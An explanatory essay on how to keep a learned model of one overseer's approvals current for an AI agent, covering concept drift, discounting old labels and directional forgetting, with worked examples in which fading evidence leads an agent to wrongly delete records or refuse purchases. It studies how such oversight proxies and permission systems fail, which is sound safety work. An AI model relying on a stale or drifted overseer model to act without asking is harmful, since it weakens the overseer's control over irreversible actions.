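# Updating a learned model of one person's judgments without forgetting those that still hold

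## A model that stands in for an overseer, and why updating it is hard

An overseer model is a machine-learning model that predicts how one particular person, the overseer, would answer if an AI system asked her about a case. The overseer is the person whose approval the system should follow. A case might be a purchase, a meeting to move, or an outside company's request for a customer file. The model learns from labels, each of which is one answer the overseer gave to one case, stored with its date. If the model is good enough, the system can act on its prediction instead of asking her.

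People usually change their minds about some matters and not others, so such a model needs new labels from time to time. Those labels cover whichever questions happened to come up. Training on them has to update the judgments that changed while preserving those that did not. Machine-learning researchers study versions of this problem under the names continual learning and concept drift. Other researchers study the human side by asking the same person the same question twice.

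### Why an agent would predict instead of asking

Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes an agent, Arthur, that works for a human, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each action "if he considered it at length" and takes the action with the highest estimate. These ratings are hard to learn because a system can collect thousands of Hugh's quick answers but hardly any of his considered ones. In practice the model learns the quick answers, and its designers hope they are close to the considered ones.

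Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) built an early working version in *Trial without Error*. A person watched an AI agent play Atari games for about four and a half hours and blocked every move that would cause a catastrophe, which in Pong meant letting the paddle go near the bottom of the screen. The system stored each move with a label, blocked or not. A neural network, the Blocker, learned to reproduce these labels and then permanently replaced the person. It prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the agent could die in more varied ways, it died at a rate of 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

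A more recent model predicts something closer to everyday approval. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant could share in a range of situations, then predicted each person's "always" and "never" answers on questions held back from training. The model was right 85.1% of the time. When it answered only where its confidence was high, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it then decided just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user. Accuracy was 66.9% with none of a person's own answers, and 77.7% with her answers to between one and four queries. The test held back questions but not later dates, so these figures don't measure how well the model predicts a person's judgments after her views change. Wu and colleagues note that a user's preferences may change with her circumstances, as when she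 stops trusting a company, and leave this to future work.

The alternative is to keep asking the overseer. An agent may need many pieces of data for one errand, and the overseer's answers get worse as the interruptions add up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one clearly dangerous command appeared among the ordinary prompts, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic now lets a classifier decide by default, and it blocked 89% of the same commands. That classifier looks for harmful actions in general and does not model any one user. The testers' results still matter for overseer models, because these models learn from the overseer's answers, including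 those given on reflex.

*Always allow* buttons also cut the interruptions, but the permissions they grant never expire. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) instead proposes lightweight models of a user's past approvals and denials, partly because a learned preference covers similar actions and can decay over time.

### What happens to the labels when the agent asks less

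Cohen and Hutter (2020) formalise this trade-off in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. They describe an idealised agent that learns to collect reward and can let a mentor choose the action at any step. The agent has beliefs about how the world works and separate beliefs about how the mentor chooses. At each step, it calculates the reward it could get in the worst case across the world-models it finds most credible. It then draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from its beliefs and calculates the reward the mentor would collect if both were true. The agent defers if the mentor's reward exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

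The theorems assume little about the mentor. The mentor follows some policy, a rule that gives each action a probability based on everything that has happened so far. The agent starts with a countable list of candidate policies, each with some prior probability, and the true one must be on the list. The mentor need not be optimal and may act partly at random. The mentor's views may also change. Someone who refuses a kind of purchase for 29 weeks and approves it afterwards is still following a single policy, and the theorems apply to her as long as that policy is on the list.

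The trouble lies in how the agent learns which policy is the true one. For two candidate policies $A$ and $B$, Bayes' rule gives the agent's relative belief as

$$\frac{\text{belief in } A}{\text{belief in } B} = \frac{\text{prior of } A}{\text{prior of } B} \times \prod_{k \,\in\, \text{asked}} \frac{A(a_k)}{B(a_k)}$$

where $A(a_k)$ is the probability that $A$ gave, in light of everything before step $k$, to the action $a_k$ the mentor actually chose, and $B(a_k)$ is the same for $B$. The product runs only over the steps at which the agent asked. A step at which the agent acted alone adds nothing. Take two candidate mentors who agree about everything until week 30 and then part ways over spending. Their relative standing cannot move until the agent asks a question on which they differ, and it is asking less and less. The theorems concern the long run and set no limit on how late that question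 may come. Cohen and Hutter's agent can afford this, because reward keeps telling it how well it is doing. In one of their examples the mentor flips a fair coin while heads pays more than tails, and the agent learns to favour heads. A system whose whole purpose is to follow the overseer's judgment has no such second source.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) removed the reward, which brings the set-up close to an overseer model. Its imitator keeps a set of credible models of the person. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, and asks the person with the remaining probability. If one model gives "approve" 0.9 and "refuse" 0.1 while another gives 0.7 and 0.3, the minimums are 0.7 and 0.1, so the imitator asks one time in five. Once the models agree, it stops asking. In a toy simulation with about half a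 million candidate models, the imitator asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or on roughly 4% of decisions, since most steps didn't call for one. It learned unevenly. After 1,000 steps of one run, the odds were above a trillion to one on every taste of the client who came up most often, but only four to one on one taste of a client who came up a quarter as often.

This imitator can in principle cope with a change of mind, since a credible model that predicts the change will then differ from the others in its predictions and so trigger a question. But allowing for the change raises Cohen and colleagues' upper bound on how much the imitator asks. The bound grows with roughly the fourth power of $1/w$, where $w$ is the prior probability of the person's true policy. A policy with a change of mind at a particular date takes longer to write down than one without. If the prior halves with every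 extra bit of description, each bit used to specify the date raises the bound about sixteenfold. This is a worst-case bound, not a forecast of how many questions a real system would need. Cohen and colleagues also concede that in many real settings no list of candidates will contain the true policy.

Asking the overseer fewer questions yields fewer labels, especially for dangerous cases. While the Pong agent of Saunders and colleagues was still clumsy, about one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the human collected 120 examples in four hours at 0.8 seconds per observation. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, the ratio fell to about one in 100,000, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Asking only when unsure also misses changes in views that the model predicts with confidence. The agent keeps fetching Coke for someone who now prefers Sprite, an error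 that *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes as being "confidently wrong".

### Shifts, noise and forgetting

When a new label contradicts the model, the overseer may have changed her view or just answered differently that day. A genuine shift is a lasting change in how she judges a kind of case, meaning a group of cases, such as spending, on which her judgments tend to hold or change together. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) separates real drift, which moves the boundary between answers, from virtual drift, which changes only how often different cases turn up. A rise in purchases in December is virtual drift, so it gives no reason to revise what the model predicts about any of them.

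Response noise is variation in a person's answers to the same case without a lasting change of view, and it is common. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, with a rate of 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but even a rough figure like this makes one contrary label weak evidence of a shift. Among 404 people who answered moral questions over at least three sessions, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found less stable answers on the scenarios people thought harder. A run of contradictions on hard cases can therefore be noise that looks like a change of view. Faulty labels can also make a model much worse. Saunders and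 colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes among the 20,000 frames used to train an early Road Runner Blocker, and after retraining the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

A change is partial when the overseer's judgments shift on some kinds of case and their earlier judgments on the others still hold. Drift researchers similarly distinguish global drift, which affects the whole data stream, from local drift, which affects particular regions or classes.

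Catastrophic forgetting happens in the model, regardless of what the overseer does. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes it as a sharp drop in performance on earlier tasks after a model updates on later ones. A neural network uses the same weights for many kinds of case, and training adjusts them to reduce error only on the examples at hand, so performance on other cases can get worse. Saunders and colleagues saw this in their game-playing agent. After it had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3 during further training. The forbidden attempts stopped when the agent no longer learned or chose moves at random. The Blocker had stopped learning when the human retired, so it did not forget, but it also could not have adapted if she had changed her mind.

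An update can thus leave the system acting on a view the overseer has dropped, or cause it to lose a view she still holds. Faster forgetting makes the first error less likely and the second more likely.

### An overseer who changes her mind about spending

Suppose an overseer gives 100 labels a week, spread over four kinds of case. At the start of week 30, her view on spending changes, but her other views stay the same. Mistakes about deletion do the most harm, because no one can restore the records.

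| Kind of case | Labels a week | Labels by the end of week 29 | Her view in week 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 60 | 1,740 | Changes |
| Scheduling | 30 | 870 | Stays |
| Sharing data | 9 | 261 | Stays |
| Deleting records | 1 | 29 | Stays |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the spending cases are all purchases of a kind she refused before week 30 and approves from then on. She has always refused deletions. A steady 100 labels a week is a generous assumption, given how quickly the agents above stop asking.

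Training only on new labels corrects the model on spending at once but may make it wrong about deletion. A model built afresh from week 30 alone has only one deletion label, and if she answers against her own settled view one time in ten, there is a one-in-ten chance that this label is the opposite of what she thinks. Continuing to train the old network on week 30 is hardly safer, since 60 of the 100 examples now push it towards approval and only one pushes it towards refusing deletions. Wu and colleagues suspected similar spillover in their model of a user who shared data freely in some domains and refused in others; the model was right about that user only 49.0% of the time. The damage would also be hard to see, because a model that is wrong about every deletion and right about everything else still agrees with 99 of the week's 100 labels. Training on all labels equally preserves the 29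 old deletion labels, but also 1,740 outdated refusals on spending. If the model gives the majority answer and ignores dates, new approvals arriving at 60 a week do not outnumber the old refusals until week 59, and for more than six months the agent turns down purchases she would approve. Giving labels less weight as they age is a compromise between the two policies, but a single rate of fading then has to suit both spending, with 60 labels a week, and deletion, with one.

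## Theory: giving recent labels more weight

The simplest way to keep an overseer model current is to reduce the weight of old labels at one fixed rate as they age. The best rate depends on how fast the overseer's views change and how noisy her answers are, and both can vary by type of case.

### Windows and discount factors

A sliding window gives the latest $n$ labels full weight and ignores the rest. Exponential weighting gradually reduces each label's weight as newer labels arrive. A label's age $a$ is the number of labels that have arrived since, and its weight is $\gamma^a$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the newest label has weight 1, the one before it 0.99, and a label of age 100 about 0.37.

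The weights add up to a finite total even if the record never ends. Call the total $S = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ Multiplying by $\gamma$ gives the same series without its first term, so $\gamma S = S - 1$ and

$$S = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

A discount factor of 0.99 therefore leaves the model with at most 100 labels' worth of weight, and 0.999 with at most 1,000.

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analysed both schemes for a gambler choosing among slot-machine arms whose average payouts jump at unknown times. The gambler's confidence in an arm depends on the discounted count, which is the sum of the weights on past plays of that arm. They proved that both schemes come close to the best achievable result, with losses measured against always playing the best arm. They also showed that if a method's losses grow only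 as $\log T$ over $T$ plays when payouts are stable, its losses must grow at least as fast as $T/\log T$, nearly in proportion to the number of plays, when payouts can jump.

In work on language models, *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies the same exponential weight to dated human preferences, using one discount factor for all preferences.

### The best window for one kind of case

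Suppose the model only has to estimate the probability that the overseer approves a certain kind of case. Each label is 1 for approval or 0 for refusal, and the estimate is the average of the last $n$ labels.

This estimate can be wrong because of noise or because of lag. If each label has variance $s^2$ and the labels are independent, their average has variance $s^2/n$. If the true probability also moves by $d$ with each label, always in the same direction, then the average trails behind it. The labels in the window are about $n/2$ steps old on average, so the estimate lags by about $dn/2$. Adding the variance to the square of the lag gives the expected squared error:

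$$E(n) \approx \frac{s^2}{n} + \frac{d^2 n^2}{4}.$$

A longer window shrinks the first term and inflates the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives $-s^2/n^2 + d^2 n/2 = 0$, and so

$$n = \left(\frac{2s^2}{d^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

If $s^2 = 0.25$, the variance of a yes-or-no answer when yes and no are equally likely, and $d = 0.001$ per label, then at 60 labels a week the approval probability drifts by six percentage points a week. The best window is the cube root of 500,000, or about 79 labels, and the typical error (the square root of $E$) is about 7 percentage points. The error rises to 11 points with a window of 20 labels, because of noise, and to 15 points with a window of 300, because of lag.

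With a tenth of the drift, the best window grows to 368 labels, and with a hundredth, to 1,710. As $d$ goes to 0, $n$ grows without limit, because a label on a view that never changes never goes out of date. One window therefore can't suit both a shifting and a stable kind of case. A window of 79 labels, which is right for the shifting kind, would discard nearly all the evidence on the stable kind.

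Exponential weights with a discount factor $\gamma$ close to 1 and a total weight of $n/2$ produce the same noise and lag as a window of $n$ labels. The 79-label window corresponds to a total weight of about 40, or $\gamma \approx 0.975$.

The best window length also depends on the pattern of the drift. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that meets a series of tasks and trains on the last $W$ of them. The best $W$ is unlimited if the tasks stay within a fixed region, finite if they wander at random, and 1 if they move steadily in one direction. The last result differs from the 79 above because the paper's cost function has no term like $s^2/n$. It includes how spread out the tasks in the window are and how far the window's average moves between tasks, but not the benefit of averaging away noise in the labels. An overseer supplies one noisy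 label at a time, so averaging helps even under steady drift.

Their result for random wandering also applies when the noise term is restored. If each step has variance $q$, the squared lag of an average over $n$ labels is about $qn/3$, and the best window becomes $\sqrt{3s^2/q}$. For steps of 0.001, up or down at random, the best window is about 870 labels instead of 79, because the steps partly cancel and old labels stay useful for longer.

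After a single sudden change, a long training window mainly slows adaptation. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) tested windows of 100 to 2,000 examples on a detector of unusual data. After the data changed, the detector with the longest window adapted more slowly than the one with the shortest but eventually performed better. The final design combines models with windows of 1,000 to 3,000 examples.

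### Bounds for more general models

A real overseer model has to learn a rule that separates approvals from refusals using many features of a case. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, cover this situation. Their learner picks a yes-or-no rule from a class with VC dimension $\nu$, which is the largest number of cases that rules in the class can label in every possible combination. It trains on the latest $r$ labels, while the distribution of cases and answers changes by at most $\Delta$ from one label to the next. Up to constants, its error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most

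$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu}{r}} + r\Delta.$$

The best $r$ is of order $(\nu/\Delta^2)^{1/3}$, and the resulting excess error is of order $(\nu\Delta)^{1/3}$. The exponents match the single-number case, where the window also scales as drift to the power $-2/3$ and the typical error as drift to the power $1/3$.

The derivation above assumes drift of constant size and direction, and gives an expected error with explicit constants. The general bound allows any drift within the limit $\Delta$, and gives a worst-case guarantee. It also counts changes in the mix of cases as drift, so a rise in purchases every December can count against old labels even if the overseer's view of purchases stays the same. Both results assume independent labels, which is optimistic for one person. Twenty approvals clicked on reflex in one sitting carry less information than twenty considered answers on different days, so $s^2/n$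 understates the noise.

Mazzetto and Upfal's main advance is an algorithm that doesn't need to know $\Delta$. It starts with the latest label and keeps doubling the window. At each step it compares the latest $r$ labels with the latest $2r$, and it stops when the two differ by more than a threshold that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{r}$. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the best upper bound that any window could give. The guarantee depends on how far the distribution has been from its present state, so small changes that cancel out don't accumulate. An overseer who wavers on a few borderline cases never moves far from her current view, so the algorithm can keep using her old labels. Mazzetto and Upfal also show that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

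A learner can track a changing view with less error when the labels are clean. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) assumes that the mix of cases stays fixed and that every label matches the person's current view. Under those assumptions and constant drift, the error is of order $\sqrt{\nu\Delta\log(1/\Delta)}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a drift of 0.001 with $\nu = 1$ gives 0.03, compared with 0.1 from the bound for noisy labels. People's answers are far from error-free, as the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed.

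*Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats a more realistic middle case, where each label's chance of being wrong varies from case to case but stays below some limit under one half. An overseer who errs one time in ten fits this description. In principle the excess error again scales as $\sqrt{\nu\Delta}$, up to logarithms, but the method that achieves this can take impractically long to run. For rules that draw a straight boundary between approvals and refusals, with no cases too close to it, Ma and colleagues give a fast algorithm whose excess error scales as $\Delta^{1/3}$, and evidence that no fast algorithm can improve on that power. Up to a logarithm, their algorithm retrains on blocks of about $\Delta^{-2/3}$ labels, which is the same exponent as in the simple derivation.

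The learner also has to keep asking questions for as long as the person's judgments drift. Hanneke and colleagues describe a version of their learner that requests labels only for cases near its current boundary. When boundaries are straight and cases are evenly spread, it asks about a fraction of cases that is roughly $\sqrt{\nu\Delta}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This fraction is small when drift is slow, but unlike the deferral rate of Cohen and Hutter's agent, it doesn't fall to zero over time.

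None of these bounds protects a rare kind of case. In the earlier example, where only the view on spending changes in week 30, the new view disagrees with the old one on 60% of cases. Suppose the model gives one answer per kind of case, so that $\nu = 4$. Leaving out constants and the allowance for bad luck, the bound of Hanneke and colleagues after 100 new labels is about 0.13 for a window that starts at the change and about 0.59 for one that covers the whole record. Choosing the window with the lower bound therefore means dropping everything from before week 30, including the 29 deletion labels that are still valid. This is sensible if only average error matters, since deletions are only one case in a hundred.

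### One discount factor for four kinds of case

With a discount factor of 0.99 per label, the weights of all the labels add up to 100. Each of the four kinds of case gets a part of that total in proportion to how often it comes up, so spending gets about 60 labels' worth, scheduling 30, data sharing 9 and deletion 1.

The figure for deletion is an average, because the total weight of the deletion labels falls from 1.58 just after a new label to 0.58 just before the next. One deletion label arrives each week, and each week's 100 labels multiply the weight of earlier ones by $0.99^{100}$, or 0.37. The newest label has a weight of 1 and outweighs the 28 before it combined, so a model that follows the weighted majority has the same one-in-ten risk of being wrong about deletion as one trained on a single week's labels. With equal weights, at least 15 of the 29 labels would have to be slips for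 the majority to be wrong.

Slower fading helps deletion and hurts spending:

| Discount factor per label | Weight on spending, end of week 29 | Weight on deletion, end of week 29 | Weeks until new approvals of purchases outweigh old refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.999 | 567 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| 0.9999 | 1,510 | 25 | 22 |
| 1 (no fading) | 1,740 | 29 | 29 |

A factor of 0.999 is a tolerable compromise if nearly seven weeks of wrongly refused purchases do little harm. With 0.9999, the record is too short for the fading to make much difference. Engineers who track changing physical systems commonly use factors between 0.99 and 0.9999. They usually choose the factor by trial and error, and performance can be extremely sensitive to the choice, according to *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (Goel, Bruce and Bernstein, 2020). Yehuda Koren found that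 fading old Netflix film ratings made predictions worse.

### How fading labels bring back a default

Many models also include a pull towards some default answer, which stops them from reading too much into a handful of labels. For a single approval probability, the estimate with such a pull is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i + \lambda p_0}{\sum_i w_i + \lambda},$$

where $y_i$ is the answer on label $i$, $w_i$ its weight and $p_0$ the default. The pull acts like $\lambda$ extra labels that never age.

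Suppose $\lambda$ is 5, the default is 0.5, and all 29 deletion labels are refusals. With equal weights, the model estimates the chance that the overseer would approve a deletion as $2.5/34$, or 7%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the deletion labels have a total weight of about 1, and the estimate rises to $2.5/6$, or 42%. After a few weeks without a deletion label, it is close to 50%, even though none of her answers suggests that she has become more willing to approve deletions. If the default is instead 0.8, perhaps because she approves most things, the estimate is 67%, and an agent that acts whenever approval is more likely than refusal will delete the records.

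Linear models with many features can behave the same way. *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* (2019) describes a method that fades old observations but holds the pull at constant strength. *Randomized Exploration for Non-Stationary Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2019) gives the resulting estimate in closed form. Rescaled so that the newest label has weight 1, it is

$$\hat{\theta}_t = \Big(\sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \gamma^{\,t-1-s} x_s x_s^{\top} + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \gamma^{\,t-1-s} x_s y_s,$$

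where $x_s$ lists the features of case $s$, $y_s$ is the answer and $I$ is the identity matrix. If a feature marks deletion cases and no new deletion cases arrive, its contribution to both sums fades while $\lambda I$ stays. The coefficient on that feature slides to zero, and the prediction falls back on whatever the other features imply.

The slide can be avoided by also applying the discount factor to the pull toward the default, as in the version of least squares that Goel and colleagues describe. The pull then weakens as fast as the labels do, so their relative influence stays the same and the estimate on deletion doesn't change. But the evidence behind that estimate still shrinks, so the formal uncertainty along the untested feature keeps growing, and a single mistaken label can overturn years of consistent answers.

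### Ageing each kind of case separately

A label can instead lose weight only when a new label arrives for the same kind of case, such as deletion or spending. With a factor of 0.99 per new label, the 29 deletion labels keep a total weight of about 25. The model adapts to new judgments about spending nearly as fast as before, because new approvals outweigh the old refusals after 69 spending labels, or a little over a week.

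Ageing labels by count makes the model slow to correct when the overseer does change her mind about deletion. At one label a week, new answers would need 23 weeks to outweigh the old ones. Ageing by count also ignores how much time has passed. If no deletion case comes up for two years, the last labels still count in full, although she may have changed her view since. Garivier and Moulines make the corresponding point about slot machines, where an arm's payout can change while nobody plays it.

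Designers can go further and give each kind of case its own discount factor. The formula for the best window then applies to each kind with its own $s^2$ and $d$, so the model can keep every label for a stable kind and quickly forget old labels for a fast-changing one. But the designers have to estimate how fast each view drifts, and they have the least evidence about the kinds with the fewest labels. For example, they might compare the first half of the 29 deletion labels with the second half. If the overseer makes a mistake one time in ten, the difference between the halves has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so a change smaller than about 22 points would be hard to tell from noise.

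Windows that set their own length have the same problem. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes detectors that compare a model's performance over two stretches of data and keep old samples until they find a significant difference. Mazzetto and Upfal's doubling algorithm could also run on each kind of case separately, but with 29 yes-or-no labels its check can never detect a change. The last comparison it can make is between the latest 8 labels and the latest 16, whose averages can differ by at most 0.5, while the threshold for that comparison is at least 0.7. The algorithm would use the latest 16 labels whatever the overseer had said.

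Designers could also set a minimum weight for each label. A minimum of 0.1 raises the total weight of the deletion labels from 1.6 to about 4, counted just after a new label. But it also keeps 1,740 outdated refusals on spending at a tenth of their original weight, and new approvals need about 22 weeks to outweigh them. Setting a minimum for the total weight of each kind of label instead avoids this problem. If the deletion weights always add up to at least 10, the default has less influence. But scaling them all up by the same factor keeps their proportions the same, so the newest label still supplies 63% of the evidence and, if that label is a mistake, it still decides the majority.

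Ageing by count, separate rates and floors for each kind of case all depend on someone dividing the cases into suitable kinds. If the designers group deletion with scheduling, the combined kind receives 31 labels a week. Ageing by count at 0.99 then leaves deletion with about 3 labels' worth of weight instead of 25. Dividing cases too finely also slows learning. If spending is split into 20 kinds with 3 labels a week each, the model takes about 15 weeks to learn a single change in the overseer's mind, because it has to learn the change separately for each kind.

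Some changes in judgment don't fit within a single topic. An overseer who stops trusting one company may refuse both purchases from it and its requests for data. If a model discounts older labels separately for spending and data sharing, this one change appears as two small ones, each mixed in with labels about companies she still trusts.

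## Theory: forgetting only what new labels bear on

A model can represent a change like this one if it describes each case by several features, such as whether it is a purchase, whether it deletes records and which company it involves. A refused purchase is then evidence about purchases and about that company, but not about deletion. Directional forgetting discounts only the old evidence about the features that a new label bears on. Control engineers developed it in the 1980s for recursive least squares, a method that fits a linear model one observation at a time.

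### Recursive least squares

The linear model predicts the overseer's answer to case $t$ as $x_t^\top \theta$, where $x_t$ lists the features of the case and $\theta$ holds one coefficient per feature. If each case has only one feature, the coefficient on that feature is the probability that she approves a case with that feature. Between labels, the model stores an estimate $\hat\theta_t$ of the coefficients and a matrix $P_t$ that measures the uncertainty of the estimate. The diagonal of $P_t$ gives the variance of each coefficient in units of the variance of a single label, so a coefficient estimated from 29 equally weighted labels has a variance of 1/29.

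When she gives the answer $y_t$, the model updates both:

$$\begin{aligned}
K_t &= \frac{P_t x_t}{\gamma + x_t^\top P_t x_t} \\
\hat\theta_{t+1} &= \hat\theta_t + K_t\,(y_t - x_t^\top \hat\theta_t) \\
P_{t+1} &= \frac{1}{\gamma}\left(P_t - K_t x_t^\top P_t\right)
\end{aligned}$$

The difference $y_t - x_t^\top \hat\theta_t$ is the prediction error, and the gain $K_t$ sets how far each coefficient moves in response, with more uncertain coefficients moving further. This gives the same estimate as refitting the model to all past labels with exponentially fading weights and an equally fading pull towards the starting values, but the system doesn't have to store the labels.

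The bookkeeping is easier to follow in terms of the inverse of $P_t$, the information matrix $R_t$:

$$R_{t+1} = \gamma R_t + x_t x_t^\top.$$

When each case has its own feature, the diagonal of $R_t$ holds the discounted counts from the previous section. Each new label multiplies every count by $\gamma$ and then adds 1 to the count for its own case.

### What happens along a feature that no label touches

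Suppose a model has only two features, spending and deletion. It starts with 29 labels' worth of evidence on each, all refusals, so it estimates a 0% chance of approval for both. The next 500 cases are all purchases, and the overseer approves every one.

The deletion feature is zero in all 500 cases, so the gain on the deletion coefficient is zero and the estimate stays at 0%. But the last of the three equations divides the estimate's variance by $\gamma$ at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the variance grows by about 1% per label, and by a factor of $0.99^{-500} \approx 152$ over 500 labels. This reduces the evidence from 29 labels' worth to 0.19.

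The overseer then approves one deletion case by mistake. The gain is $1/(0.99 \times 0.19 + 1) = 0.84$, so this one mistake raises the estimate from 0% to 84%.

Engineers call this growth in variance "estimator windup". Shin and Lee (2020), in *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation*, attribute it to discounting evidence in every direction when new data replace it only in some. In an extreme case, Goel and colleagues fitted a ten-coefficient model to data that carried information in only six directions. With a discount factor of 0.999, the variance in the other four grew until rounding errors made the estimates diverge.

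### Discounting only some directions

Goel and colleagues prevent this by changing the discounting step. For each new label, their method does the following:

1. It splits the stored information $R_t$ into perpendicular directions. Each direction is a weighted combination of features, with its own amount of information.
2. It measures how large a component the new case has along each direction.
3. It multiplies the information by $\gamma$ in the directions where that component exceeds a threshold, and leaves the rest alone.
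4. It adds the information from the new label and updates the estimate.

In symbols,

$$R_{t+1} = \Lambda_t R_t \Lambda_t + x_t x_t^\top,$$

where the matrix $\Lambda_t$ scales the tested directions by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ and the others by 1. It appears on both sides of $R_t$, so the information in tested directions shrinks by $\gamma$.

In the two-feature example the directions are just spending and deletion, and a purchase has no deletion component:

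| | Start | After 500 purchases, uniform forgetting | After 500 purchases, directional forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate on spending | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Evidence on spending, in labels | 29 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Estimate on deletion | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Evidence on deletion, in labels | 29 | 0.19 | 29 |
| Estimate on deletion after one approval | 3.4% | 84% | 3.4% |

Both versions learn the overseer's new view on spending equally fast, and their estimates pass 50% after 26 approvals. Only directional forgetting keeps her old refusals of deletion at full weight, so one mistaken approval barely changes its estimate for deletion. But if she has really changed her mind about deletion, directional forgetting needs 26 labels to learn this, while uniform forgetting needs one.

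When every case has exactly one feature, directional forgetting is the same as ageing labels by count within each kind of case, and it corrects the model just as slowly. It offers an advantage over that method only when features overlap.

### Overlapping features

Kulhavý and Kárný introduced directional forgetting in 1984, in a paper on tracking slowly varying parameters. Their update, which Shin and Lee use as a benchmark, simplifies to

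$$R_{t+1} = R_t + \beta_t\, x_t x_t^\top, \qquad \beta_t = \gamma - \frac{1-\gamma}{x_t^\top P_t x_t}.$$

The information changes only along the new case's features. When the model has little evidence along those features, $\beta_t$ is positive and the label adds to that evidence. Once the evidence exceeds $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ labels' worth, or 99 for $\gamma = 0.99$, $\beta_t$ turns negative and the evidence decreases. The model can therefore always change its estimate along a single feature that comes up all the time, and it keeps all its evidence about features that don't come up.

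Suppose the features for the overseer who has stopped trusting one company are "purchase", "data request", "deletion" and "this company". Her refusal of a purchase from the company is evidence about the sum of the purchase and company coefficients, but it doesn't show which of the two has changed. Later approvals of purchases from other companies and refusals of this company's data requests will show which. None of these labels changes the evidence on deletion.

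Lai and Bernstein (2024), in *SIFt-RLS*, extend this approach to several simultaneous observations and prove explicit limits on the variance. The variance never exceeds the larger of its largest starting value and $(1-\gamma)/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the cut-off below which the method ignores new data as too faint. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, $(1-\gamma)/\varepsilon$ is 0.04, equivalent to 25 labels. This guarantee holds even without new data on deletion, whereas uniform discounting has a similar guarantee only if data keep arriving in every direction.

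As Lai and Bernstein note, directional methods suit designers who don't know enough to set a separate discount factor for each direction in advance. Since these methods can't discount evidence that new labels don't bear on, designers can also use a lower factor. With 0.95 instead of 0.99, the evidence on spending would level off at 20 labels' worth and the model would follow the overseer more closely there, while the evidence on deletion would stay at 29 labels' worth.

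Real features are rarely as distinct as "purchase" and "deletion". If a neural network computes them from the text of a request, a purchase may have a faint component along the deletion direction. Suppose that component is 0.1, positive as often as negative, and the threshold in the method of Goel and colleagues is 0.05. Each purchase then applies the full discount to the deletion evidence and adds back only $0.1^2 = 0.01$ labels' worth. The evidence settles where the two balance, at $0.01/(1-0.99)$, or a single label's worth, so most of the protection is lost. The designer has to set the threshold above these faint components. The 1984 formula is less affected, because it changes the deletion entry of $R_t$ by only a hundredth as much as the spending entry.

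Directional methods can also adapt more slowly. Shin and Lee simulated the rocking motion of an aircraft wing with six unknown coefficients, and changed the coefficients abruptly after 50 seconds. Ordinary discounting converged on the new values much faster than two directional methods, one of them Kulhavý and Kárný's, even though the directional methods used a lower discount factor, which speeds adaptation. When noise replaced informative data after 60 seconds, the ordinary method's error diverged, while the directional methods' errors stayed bounded. Shin and Lee also warn that under some directional methods the variance can fall to zero in certain directions, after which the model stops adapting in those directions.

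Their own remedy still discounts everything, but it also adds a small constant $\delta$ to the information on every feature at each step, so the information can't fall below $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With their settings of $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that minimum is one label's worth, so a mistaken approval of a deletion would move the estimate halfway to 100%. This is better than 84%, but hardly safe. A larger $\delta$ would protect the estimate better but slow learning about spending.

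### Keeping an estimate and keeping confidence in it

Uniform and directional forgetting both leave the deletion estimate at 0% through 500 purchases, but they differ in how much confidence the model keeps in that estimate. Neither amount is well justified. Under uniform forgetting, confidence in the overseer's view of deletion falls because she has been answering questions about purchases. If she answers twice as many in December, confidence falls twice as fast. Under directional forgetting, confidence doesn't fall at all, however old her 29 refusals are.

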